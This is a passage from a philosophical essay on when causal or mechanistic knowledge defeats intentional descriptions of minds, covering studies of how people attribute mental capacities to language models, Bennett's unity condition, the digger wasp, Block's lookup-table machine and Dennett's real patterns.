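Here *n* is the probability, given what happened earlier, that the player has the belief. Necessity is the probability that he would have acted differently without the belief, and sufficiency is the probability that he would have acted as he did with it. The exponents *a* and *b* set the weight of each part. Suppose the player has opened box 2, found it empty and walked to box 1. He is certain to believe that box 2 is empty, so *n* = 1 and that belief scores zero. If the probability that he would think the key was in box 1 was 0.5, necessity and sufficiency are both 0.9, and both exponents are 1, that belief scores 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2.

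Causal relevance correlated with the participants' rankings much more strongly (r = 0.81) than accuracy (0.36) or informativity (0.43) did. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68. The rankings of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.94, so little was left to explain. The participants apparently treated beliefs as causes, even though nobody had asked them for an explanation.

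This makes it harder to see intentional description as an alternative to causal analysis, because choosing the right belief already involves causal reasoning. It also somewhat supports the fallback argument, since two causal accounts of one act can at least appear to compete. The experiment does not show which account people would prefer, because all the statements were about beliefs, not the game's program.

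### Explaining language models to people

Language models allow a more direct test of the second prediction, because millions of people use them without knowing how they work. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are more open to using it, and linked this to a tendency to see AI as magical. That recalls Weizenbaum's remark about programs that dazzle people until someone explains them. But a person can find a machine magical without thinking it believes or wants anything. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many ways besides their knowledge.

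In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues avoided the second problem by randomly assigning 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to four groups. One group watched a video of less than five minutes that explained how language models generate text by predicting the next most probable word. A second watched a video about the models' uses, a third saw them presented as companions, and a fourth watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

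The explanation did not lower the ratings. The companion video raised them to 2.76 on average, against 2.40 for the other three groups together. Capacities that the researchers classed as cognitive scored 5.00 after the companion video and 4.47 in the other groups, while emotional ones scored 2.15 and 1.62. The emotional ratings were too low to fall much, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen a good deal. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later when they repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities.

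This is the best evidence against the second prediction, but it has limits. The researchers set the minimum sample size of their first study to detect differences of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller drop. All three videos also included a short introduction to how language models learn from data, so even the companion group had heard something about the causes. Above all, viewers learned only that the model predicts the next word, which is the task it performs, and not which parts of the network carry it out. This is much like learning that a chess computer picks the move with the highest score. A better test would teach people enough of the mechanism to answer questions about it, and ask them about the model's mind before and after.

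Seeing a model make mistakes may have more effect than hearing how it works. In Chen and colleagues' second study, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model, Theta, which gave wrong or inconsistent answers to six of them. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done so. Among people who had watched the video about uses, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33 respectively. The four groups did not differ reliably overall, so this result needs repeating. It would fit Dennett's account of how people revise an intentional description after mistakes.

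Familiarity can also lead people to see more mind in a thing. Han surveyed 23 learners before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT for programming and text mining, and found that they saw significantly more humanlike psychology in it afterwards. The study was small, and its before-and-after design cannot show whether the change came from what they learned or from the experience of using ChatGPT.

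Humanlike design and wording seem to have a limited effect on how much mind people see in AI. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 2,400 users rated a more humanlike chatbot as more humanlike (b = 0.39), but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), texts that described AI in human terms had negligible immediate effects on readers' views of it, although texts about its risks did change their views.

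These studies offer little support for Bakker's expectation that causal information will make intentional thinking break down. People who watched the explanatory video felt more able to get language models to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing (5.15 versus 4.70 out of 7). They also relied less on Theta than others did when its answers were inconsistent. Research on robots is more mixed. According to *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025), people felt more comfortable with a medical robot that announced its next action, but later work on the same robot suggested that revealing its real capabilities and processing might hinder the interaction.

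### What a change in ratings can show

All these ratings measure how inclined people are to attribute a mind to something, not whether they are justified or correct in doing so. The companion video, for example, raised the ratings of language models without changing any model. If the explanatory video had lowered the ratings, that alone would not have shown that the lower ratings were more accurate. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that the public's beliefs about whether these systems have experiences often differ from experts' beliefs, but that disagreement does not by itself show who is right.

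Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that people may keep having this impression even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They add that a psychological description of an AI system can still be justified, depending on the capacity in question and the evidence for it.

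Psychology can still bear on justification indirectly. If people would form the same impression whether or not a mind was present, the impression is poor evidence of one. Asimo's answers, for example, were random and so could not have expressed any beliefs, yet visitors credited it with somewhat more mind when the answers were evenly divided. A visitor who learned this would have good reason to discount her impression. But that reason would depend on how this particular robot worked. Learning about a different mechanism might have confirmed that the robot was keeping track of her questions.

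Predictive success would be better evidence than an impression, but researchers have to measure it separately. In their last study, Waytz and colleagues asked 42 people to describe a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, two of them in human terms and two as a strict behaviourist would. Participants felt slightly better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms (0.13 against −0.13 on a standardised scale). The study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate.

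## Which mechanisms defeat an intentional description when found

Learning that the robot Asimo answers at random would discredit a visitor's impression of its mind, but learning that it keeps track of her questions would not, so the kind of mechanism must matter. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett proposes a test for which kinds are compatible with an intentional description.

### Three possible justifications

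Bennett starts from the comparison that drives the fallback argument. Chemical explanations of behaviour rest on wider and deeper principles than explanations in terms of thoughts and wants, and they could in theory be more precise. He asks why we should not always prefer them, and considers three answers:

1. Some animal movements have no chemical explanation, but thoughts and wants can explain them.
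2. An intentional explanation groups together behaviours that no single chemical explanation covers.
3. We often do not know the chemical explanation, so we make do with an intentional one.

He associates the first answer with Descartes and thinks it is false of the actual world. The third is true, but he writes that it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if we could do no better. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a fourth answer, that people may look at an animal however they like, without justification. He thought Dennett's talk of stances often sounded like this, and that this was why it made some readers so angry.

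The fallback argument assumes that only ignorance of the mechanism can justify an intentional description. Bennett instead justifies such descriptions by how they group acts. He accepts that each act, taken by itself, has a deeper chemical explanation, which is preferable if other things are equal. Suppose a dog waits beside a rabbit's burrow on Monday, digs under a fence to reach the rabbit on Tuesday and swims a stream after it on Wednesday. Physiology can explain each act better than the dog's wants can. But a physiological classification would probably put Tuesday's digging with the digging the dog does to bury a bone, and would have no category that covers all three days' acts and excludes burying the bone. Someone who sees that the dog wants the rabbit each time can also predict that it will go after the rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use.

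### The thermostat and the chameleon

Bennett's thermostat closes its switch, turning on the heating, whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees, and opens the switch whenever its temperature rises to 70. A single kind of causal chain produces everything the thermostat does, and we can describe that chain without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concludes that it is false to say the thermostat wants to keep the room close to 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this, and that we should reject this intentional description.

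The mechanical rule also gives better predictions. Suppose the room has cooled from 70 degrees to 67. A system that wanted 68 degrees and knew the temperature would turn on the heating, but the thermostat's switch will stay open until the room cools another degree.

Bennett's general principle is the unity condition. On this principle, a system genuinely has beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

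- A single intentional account covers the class. On each occasion, the system acted as it did because it thought that this was the way to get the same kind of thing, such as food.
- No one mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

Bennett thinks a system must meet other requirements besides this condition to have beliefs. The condition can also be met to different degrees. An intentional description has no claim if it coincides with one mechanism, a strong claim if it brings together thousands, and a middling claim in between.

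A chameleon catching a fly seems a better candidate for intentional description than a thermostat. It seems to want the fly and to think that flicking out its tongue will get it. But suppose we found one fairly simple causal link, in which the fly's distance triggers the tongue and the fly's position sets its direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He counts this response as evidence for the unity condition. It is evidence about what people mean by "want" and "think", which is what he set out to analyse, but he did not test whether people respond this way. People may also be disappointed by having any explanation at all, as Weizenbaum's readers were supposed to be, rather than by the simplicity of the link. Testing this would require showing people an equally complete account of a complicated mechanism.

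A system can also fail earlier, by having nothing that resembles a goal. Ned Block described a ten-cent Coke machine that, after receiving one nickel, enters a state in which another nickel will produce the drink. He called this state a crude analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything to get a nickel. The thermostat at least does something that brings about the result it supposedly wants, so it illustrates the structure of belief and desire even though it has neither.

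### What counts as one mechanism

The unity condition would be useless without a way to count mechanisms, because any two events in a brain have something in common. Bennett counts them by how we have to describe a system's inputs and outputs.

Inputs belong to one sensory kind if we can define what they share by their intrinsic nature, as we can define a smell by its chemistry. Movements belong to one motor kind if we can define what they share by how the muscles work. Inputs belong to one evidential kind if they share only what they indicate, for example that something the animal could do would get it food. Movements belong to one instrumental kind if they share only their likely result, such as getting food. Two sorts of generalisation about an animal are therefore possible:

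- *Sensory and motor:* whenever the animal receives an input of kind S, it makes a movement of kind M.
- *Evidential and instrumental:* whenever the animal receives evidence that some movement would get it food, it makes that movement.

If an intentional explanation and a sensory and motor one cover the same behaviour, Bennett prefers the sensory and motor one. His example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. The movements usually bring it food, but we can state the rule without mentioning food. A mechanism with a few adjustable settings still counts as a single mechanism, so the chameleon's tongue movements don't qualify for an intentional description even though they can go in many directions.

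Whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. Suppose we conclude that an animal recognises fear because it reacts whenever another animal is frightened. If we then find that it is detecting the same characteristic smell each time, its inputs belong to a single sensory kind, and its reactions no longer support that conclusion.

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, explains how researchers could find out which generalisation holds. Suppose an animal makes the same movement whenever it meets a certain smell, that the smell usually comes from leopards, and that the movement usually gets the animal away from them. The observations so far fit both generalisations. Researchers would have to give the animal other evidence of leopards, and put it in situations where the usual movement would not help. If the movement is climbing the nearest tree, the tests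 might look like this:

| Situation | Prediction if the smell triggers climbing | Prediction if the animal is avoiding leopards |
|---|---|---|
| The usual smell, with an empty tree nearby | It climbs | It climbs |
| A growl, but no smell | It does not climb | It climbs or escapes another way |
| The usual smell, with a leopard visible in the tree | It climbs | It goes somewhere else |

Bennett allows that the animal might need several trials to learn what a growl means. He thinks a rigid link between smell and movement makes the intentional description unnecessary, whether the link is inborn or learned.

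The same method can decide between two intentional descriptions. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or only want them to climb trees. Bennett points out that cries given when the others are already in trees would not settle the question, because the monkey may want them to be in trees, whether by climbing up or by staying there. To support the description that involves belief, researchers would have to find cries that call for many different responses that have nothing in common except that each is appropriate when a leopard is near. Bennett doubts that anyone will find such evidence for any nonhuman animal.

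The chess computer, unlike the thermostat, meets the unity condition on Bennett's way of counting, even though one program produces all its moves. The program chooses whichever move leads to the best balance of pieces four half-moves later, and the chosen moves share only that result, so they form an instrumental kind. The generalisation that unites them describes the program, but it already refers to what each move would achieve. Finding a single program is therefore not the same as finding a single mechanism in Bennett's sense, and anyone who thinks the program defeats the intentional description needs a different argument.

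### Objections from Davidson and Peacocke

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to imply that a thing could lose its claim to beliefs because somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that Davidson had misunderstood him, and that the claim depends on "whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know it". If the chameleon's tongue depends on one simple link, then the chameleon never had thoughts about catching flies, and discovering the link would correct people's earlier mistake.

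This reply separates Bennett from the fallback argument, on which an intentional description becomes obsolete once we know the causes. On his account, whether a description is right does not depend on how much the observer knows about the animal. A complete map of the mechanisms in a dog would not weaken the claim that it seeks food, provided that the map showed many mechanisms with nothing in common but their tendency to get food. Ignorance still affects what it is reasonable to believe. A naturalist who knew nothing of the link in the chameleon might reasonably say that it wants the fly, because sometimes one has to make do, but she would be wrong.

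Bennett thinks ordinary observation is often enough to be confident that an animal meets the condition, even if we know little about nervous systems. An animal after food may run, dodge, climb, dig, swim, bite or keep still, using many different muscles, and may respond to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. It is hard to believe that one link between a sensory kind and a motor kind could produce all of that.

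The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the unity condition makes any intentional explanation spurious for a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that it matters how many kinds of stimulus trigger the creature's one kind of movement. If only one kind does, few people have a strong intuition that the creature is pursuing a goal. If a wide variety do, the creature does seem to have a goal, but it also meets the unity condition, because varied inputs are enough. Bennett dismisses the reverse case, in which one simple stimulus sets off many different movements that each suit the occasion, because an animal could not do this without detecting some difference between the occasions.

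Peacocke's objection is harder to answer if the creature has a single method for one task but is versatile elsewhere. A man may know only one way to open a tin, yet nobody would doubt that he wants what is inside. Bennett's 1993 comments suggest an answer. He thinks that if an animal's other behaviour is complex enough to justify talk of belief and desire, it may be reasonable to extend such talk to its simple behaviour too. So one has to apply the condition to the whole animal before applying it to a single habit. This makes the condition more plausible, but it also means that finding a simple mechanism behind one piece of behaviour will often do little to settle whether an intentional description applies.

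### Why the grouping must not be a coincidence

Bennett noticed a gap in his own account. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be all the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The generalisation about wards is true, but it does not explain why he hates Detroit or give us any reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might by chance have many mechanisms that all get it food. We could then group its behaviours as food-getting, but the grouping would not explain them.

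Bennett requires some reason why the mechanisms occur together, and he finds two. Evolution may have preserved them because they get food, in which case we can expect the animal to have inherited other mechanisms with the same effect. Or the animal may learn from experience which movements bring food, in which case we can expect it to use methods we have not yet seen. A designer who built in the mechanisms for their common result would be as good a reason as evolution.

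Bennett imagines "behaviorally frozen" animals, which have many finely adjusted responses but cannot add new ones or drop any that stop working. They would seem intelligent until their surroundings changed. He thinks there are probably no such animals, but that if there were, we could still explain their behaviour by their goals, since evolution would have selected the responses for what they achieve.

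Bennett also uses the unity condition against Descartes, who argued that a machine could not act sensibly in all the circumstances of life because it would need a separate arrangement of its organs for every action. Bennett agrees that a physical system needs a distinct mechanism for each rule about what to do when, but he sees no reason why a brain should not contain a vast number of them, especially since two mechanisms can share most of their matter. On this view, a researcher who traced the mechanism behind each of a dog's ways of getting food would be finding out what its being a food-seeker consists in.

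Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, does not accept that the condition separates real believers from the rest. He argues that no system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons, and that some only come closer than others. Some engineers are brilliant at seeing the case for a design, while others adopt whatever occurs to them, and it would be arbitrary to name a degree of flexibility at which real goals begin. One theorist may think a concept unifies an animal's behaviour, while another may consider it "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", that is, for a list of automatic reactions.

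A mere list, however, gives no reason to expect an item that is not yet on it, whereas Bennett's grouping does if evolution or learning explains it. Dennett agreed that evolution and learning could support such expectations, and could not see how Bennett's view differed from his own. The two views are close in practice, since Dennett had written in 1988 that confirmation of a much too simple mechanism counts against an elaborate intentional account. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about cases like the thermostat. Bennett denies that a thermostat wants anything, while Dennett regards it as a very simple intentional system and sees no sharp line between it and us.

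### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous case in which a mechanism seems to defeat an intentional description. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved a cricket a short distance away while the wasp was underground. When she came out, she brought it back to the entrance and went in again without it. He repeated this some forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

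The wasp's caution looked intelligent until the repetition suggested that a cricket at the entrance merely triggers an inspection. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. In Bennett's terms, the inputs that lead to an inspection seem to be of one sensory kind, and the wasp keeps inspecting even when she has just had all the evidence she needs.

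Fred Keijzer traced the history of the Sphex anecdote in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that authors kept repeating it while leaving out results that did not fit. Fabre had tested wasps from another colony that gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that some wasps stopped repeating the inspection and others did not. The wasps therefore vary, and at least some of them change their behavior in response to what has just happened, which they could not do if the cricket's position always triggered the inspection.

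This does not show that the wasps understand why they inspect the burrow, because repeating an action less often is one of the simplest forms of learning. Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann reported in 1980 that when two digger wasps fight over a burrow, each fights for longer the more prey she has brought there herself, regardless of how much the burrow contains. A wasp that wanted the food would do better to go by the total. In this case the wasps do seem to follow a simple cue, where people might think they were judging the burrow's value.

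Even if the wasp's inspection were perfectly rigid, that would defeat only the description that she goes in because she thinks something may be wrong. She might still hunt or find her way home by a variety of means. The anecdote became popular as evidence about insects in general, but one interrupted routine cannot support such a broad conclusion.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The thermostat and the chameleon fail because their behaviour is too simple. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine with extremely rich behaviour and argues that its internal workings alone show it has no intelligence.

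Block's imaginary machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by writing the replies that Block's invented Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

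No one could build Block's machine as he first describes it. He considers an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. A more economical version would store a single reply to each thing the other person might type. If that person has fifty turns, the machine still needs about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence consists in the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one is asked.

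Block claims only that at least one kind of process cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He does not conclude that intelligence requires a mechanism like ours. If we had traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that they process information differently. He compares his machine to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. The moves are still good once we find this out, but they are no longer evidence of Jones's skill.

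*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. Block had considered whether the machine's inability to discuss events more recent than its list might reveal its lack of intelligence. He answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss them either.

Dennett had two replies. The first was that such examples have no bearing on minds in the actual world. Physicists identify magnets by whether they attract iron, and they know which internal structure goes with this. If they found a piece of metal that attracted iron without having that structure, they would have to question their whole theory, which would matter far more than what to call the metal. Dennett thought the same of a machine that conversed by looking up its replies. He maintained that in our world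 only an intelligent, thinking agent could pass an unrestricted conversational test. This limits what we can learn from Block's example about any machine we are likely to meet, but Block was arguing about the concept of intelligence and had already granted that the machine might never exist.

Dennett's second reply was that looking up an answer is often intelligent. Navigators used to take tables of calculations to sea so that they would not have to do trigonometry on a rolling ship. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies to remarks somebody might make one day, we might admire him less, but the wit would still have been his. A table of sensible replies is also the product of somebody's earlier intelligent work, though Dennett conceded that inspecting the machine might leave us unsure whose work it was.

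This reply shows that consulting a table is not in itself a sign of mindlessness. But Wilde wrote his own table and Block's machine did not, so the reply does not establish that the machine is intelligent. Block had made much the same point when he said that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. The two philosophers agree that there is intelligence behind the machine's replies, but disagree about whether discovering the table should count against the machine.

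The unity condition does not settle the matter either. The machine has a single search routine, but its inputs and outputs share no sensory or motor kind, and one can unify them only as sensible replies to what someone has said. The replies also go together for a good reason, since the programmers chose them for being sensible. But Bennett never claimed that his condition was sufficient, and he suggested a further requirement that would exclude the machine. The internal routes that produce two responses should be more likely to overlap when the responses serve the same goal.

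The routes in Block's machine barely overlap. Suppose Aunt Bertha comes from Leeds, and a programmer changes one stored conversation so that she comes from York. Every other conversation will still mention Leeds. If Aunt Bertha herself came to believe that she was born in York, she would answer many questions differently, including some that nobody had thought of. The machine has no single state that plays the part of this belief, so an intentional description of it can refer only to a very long list of separate entries. Researchers can change the internal states of language models to investigate whether they are more like Aunt Bertha or more like the list.

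Overlap also distinguishes the table from another of Block's examples, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the result to make a robot behave exactly as that person would. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, because it would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy. But a small change to one part of the simulated brain could alter many of the robot's later answers, just as a change in the real brain would. If the table's problem is that its entries do not interact, the simulation does not have that problem, and Block gives little reason beyond his opinion to treat the two alike.

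### A body worked by remote control

In his 1983 book *Sense and Content*, Peacocke described a human-looking body that Martians control by radio. Their computer stores a vast list of what a typical person would do given each possible combination of past and stimulus, and makes the body do it. The body would behave in every way like a believer, but most people would say it had no beliefs once they learned how it was controlled.

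A radio link between a body and its controller cannot by itself defeat an intentional description. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons remove the narrator's brain and keep it in a vat, where it controls his body by radio. He goes on wanting and believing things as before, although he has trouble deciding where he is. If a Martian instead controls the body by radio, deciding each movement as it goes along, the beliefs and desires behind the movements are the Martian's. The body reaches for a glass because the Martian wants it to look thirsty. An observer who assumes the body is thirsty will predict well only as long as the Martian keeps pretending.

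Block similarly contrasts his machine with a two-way radio. Both pass on somebody else's intelligence, but a person speaking through a radio has to hear the questions, whereas the machine's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins. Peacocke's body combines the two, receiving its movements by radio from a computer that looks them up, so the objections to Block's table also apply to it.

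Dennett wrote in 1980 that almost no discovery in psychology or brain science could show that human beings lack beliefs. He made an exception for science-fiction discoveries, such as that some people are "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians". Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that this exception is inconsistent with Dennett's own theory. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as rational is an intentional system, whatever is going on inside. The puppets would meet this condition with or without receivers in their heads. If we would still refuse to call them believers, as Dennett agreed, then our ordinary concept of belief must depend partly on what happens inside.

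A defender of Dennett could answer that the observer has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. The body and the Martian together are an intentional system, and the Martian's goals predict its behaviour better than the body's supposed goals do. This answer suits a live operator but is less convincing for Peacocke's computer, which has no goals of its own to compete with those we ascribe to the body. There Dennett would have to fall back on what he said about the lookup table, that the real agents are whoever worked out the responses in advance. In either case, an observer needs to know something about the causes of the behaviour to say whose beliefs explain it, so Stich's point holds to that extent.

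### Errors that rationality cannot explain

A causal account can also replace an intentional description when a system with nothing strange inside it makes a mistake. Dennett held that when people's behaviour surprises us, we first revise our view of what they know or want, and turn to the design stance only in extreme cases, such as insanity. Stich thought this was plainly wrong about everyday errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change for a quarter, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

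A more detailed account of the error would describe a procedure. Suppose the boy always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. If a customer pays 50 cents for a drink that costs 27, he works out 7 − 0 = 7 and 5 − 2 = 3, and hands over 37 cents instead of 23. If the drink costs 25 cents, his method gives 35, so he will hand over the correct 25 only if he remembers the answer. Anyone who knows his method can predict these errors, whereas an observer who assumed he was rational would expect him to give 23 and 25 cents.

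Dennett took such cases to show the limits of the intentional stance. He accepted that we predict lapses in ordinary psychological language, as when we say that an opponent will forget about our knight once we have moved our queen. But he regarded these predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness, which would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if anyone made them rigorous. Stich replied that we can coherently use beliefs to describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. He also gives the example of an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. We explain what the astronaut did by what he believed and what he failed to take into account, without needing to know anything about his brain.

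Stich's own explanation is that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal of rationality. We find it easy to ascribe beliefs to someone who makes the mistakes we make, and hard when we cannot imagine making the person's mistakes. This explains the cases of the boy, the astronaut and the insane without supposing that we suddenly change stance. It also implies that an intentional description may fail because of the observer's limits as well as the system's, since a creature that found our errors incomprehensible might have trouble seeing us as believers.

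The boy's faulty method of subtraction replaces very little of what we would ordinarily say about him. It explains why he handed over 37 cents, but not why he was counting out change, or why he would be embarrassed to learn of the mistake and would try to correct it. To explain those, we can still refer to what he wants and what he thinks he owes.

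## What a complete physical description leaves out

To know the boy's faulty method of subtraction is to know only a small part of what causes his behavior. A defender of the fallback argument can accept that this knowledge leaves most of the boy's beliefs and wants in place, but reply that a complete causal account would leave nothing for them to explain. The extreme case is a predictor who knows every physical fact about people and can calculate everything that follows from those facts. Unlike McCarthy's robots, this predictor always has the answer in time.

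### The Martians and the share order

In *True Believers*, Dennett points out that we could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He argues that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But with people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

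This reply seems to make belief depend on our limits. The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed this objection by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Like the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, they can calculate the future from the present state of every particle. On Wall Street they see only clouds of particles, yet they can predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing level of the Dow Jones, without supposing that anybody wants or believes anything. If we are not believers from their point of view, then whether we are believers seems to depend on who is observing us.

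Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. He could have dialled differently or used other words, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on the same way. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared the order to a spark plug. Many different devices fit the same socket and work equally well, and a person who does not know this has not understood the engine.

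The Martians know every fact about what the broker did, but not which differences would have mattered. They could find out by calculating what the market would have done if he had used other words. Physics would determine the result of each calculation, but not which ones to carry out. The Martians might even group all the movements that have the same effect on the market and name the group, without ascribing a belief to anyone. The example therefore supports Dennett's claim that a pattern exists more strongly than his further claim that it can be described only from the intentional stance.

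He tried again with a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after following the car through every junction, including one five miles away where it brakes just in time to avoid a collision, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

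A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also calculate the Earthling's prediction, since the Earthling consists of particles too. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would watch the prediction appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and still be baffled that someone with so little information could get it right. He also noticed a flaw in his story, which is that a Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats her as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett concluded that any beings who observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, so the Martians would at least have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they failed to apply them to us.

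### Patterns in noisy dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used six printed frames, A to F, to explain what he meant by a pattern that is really there. Each frame has ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to form five black bars, and then adding random noise. Notes from IIT Kanpur list the noise rates for A to F as 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%. The bars are obvious in frame D, which has the least noise, but invisible in frame F.

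The mathematician Gregory Chaitin called a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By this definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anybody has found it. One can send any frame by giving the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, but sending frame D as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…" takes far fewer.

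How much the pattern saves depends on the noise. It takes about ten bits to give the number of one dot out of 900, so listing the nine or so exceptions in frame D takes about 90 bits. The same method would take over 2,000 bits for frame A, which has about 225 exceptions, so the sender needs a better code. If each dot has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, the best possible code needs on average

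−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per dot to record the exceptions. For the six frames, this gives the following totals, to which the sender must add a few bits to state the pattern itself:

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Mentioning the bars in frame F does not shorten its description, because the exceptions have wiped out the bars. Dennett therefore denied that the frame contains the pattern, although he knew the program had started with it. So data can lack a pattern even when their complete causal history includes it.

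Different processes can also produce the same pattern. Dennett made similar bars by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions, then repeatedly choosing a small group of neighbouring dots and giving them all the colour of the majority. This produced sharp edges that nobody had drawn. A careful observer can tell these frames from the others because their edges are more often slightly out of place, but it may still be reasonable to describe both kinds as bars with noise.

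### A world whose physics is completely known

Dennett then turned to Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells in which McCarthy had placed his robots. Someone who knows its single rule can work out everything that happens on the grid, yet people who watch it soon start talking about things other than cells. A glider, for example, is a group of five cells that reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. An eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Cells never move, so there is no motion at the level of the rule, but the same glider can cross the whole grid.

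Suppose someone wants to know where a glider in Conway's Game of Life will be after 400 steps. If she applies the rule, she has to check at least the 25 cells in and around the glider at every step, or 10,000 cells. If she knows how gliders behave, she can move it 100 cells along the diagonal. She takes a small risk, because something she has not noticed may be in the way.

The reduction in work is much greater for a chess computer built out of Life patterns. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett estimated that predicting a chess move by the rule would mean updating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10¹⁸ cell updates. Someone who knows which patterns stand for which moves can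 instead predict the move by working out the best one in her head, with the same risk of error as for any other chess computer.

A being that could update all those cells instantly would not need to describe them as a glider or a chess game, but the cells would still allow that shorter description. The glider and the chess game therefore exist however fast an observer can calculate. Whether such a pattern can also be a cause is a separate question.

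### Two observers who choose different patterns

The same data may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bars and accepts an error rate like that of frame E. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a much more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is making just as much money, because his simpler system lets him place more bets.

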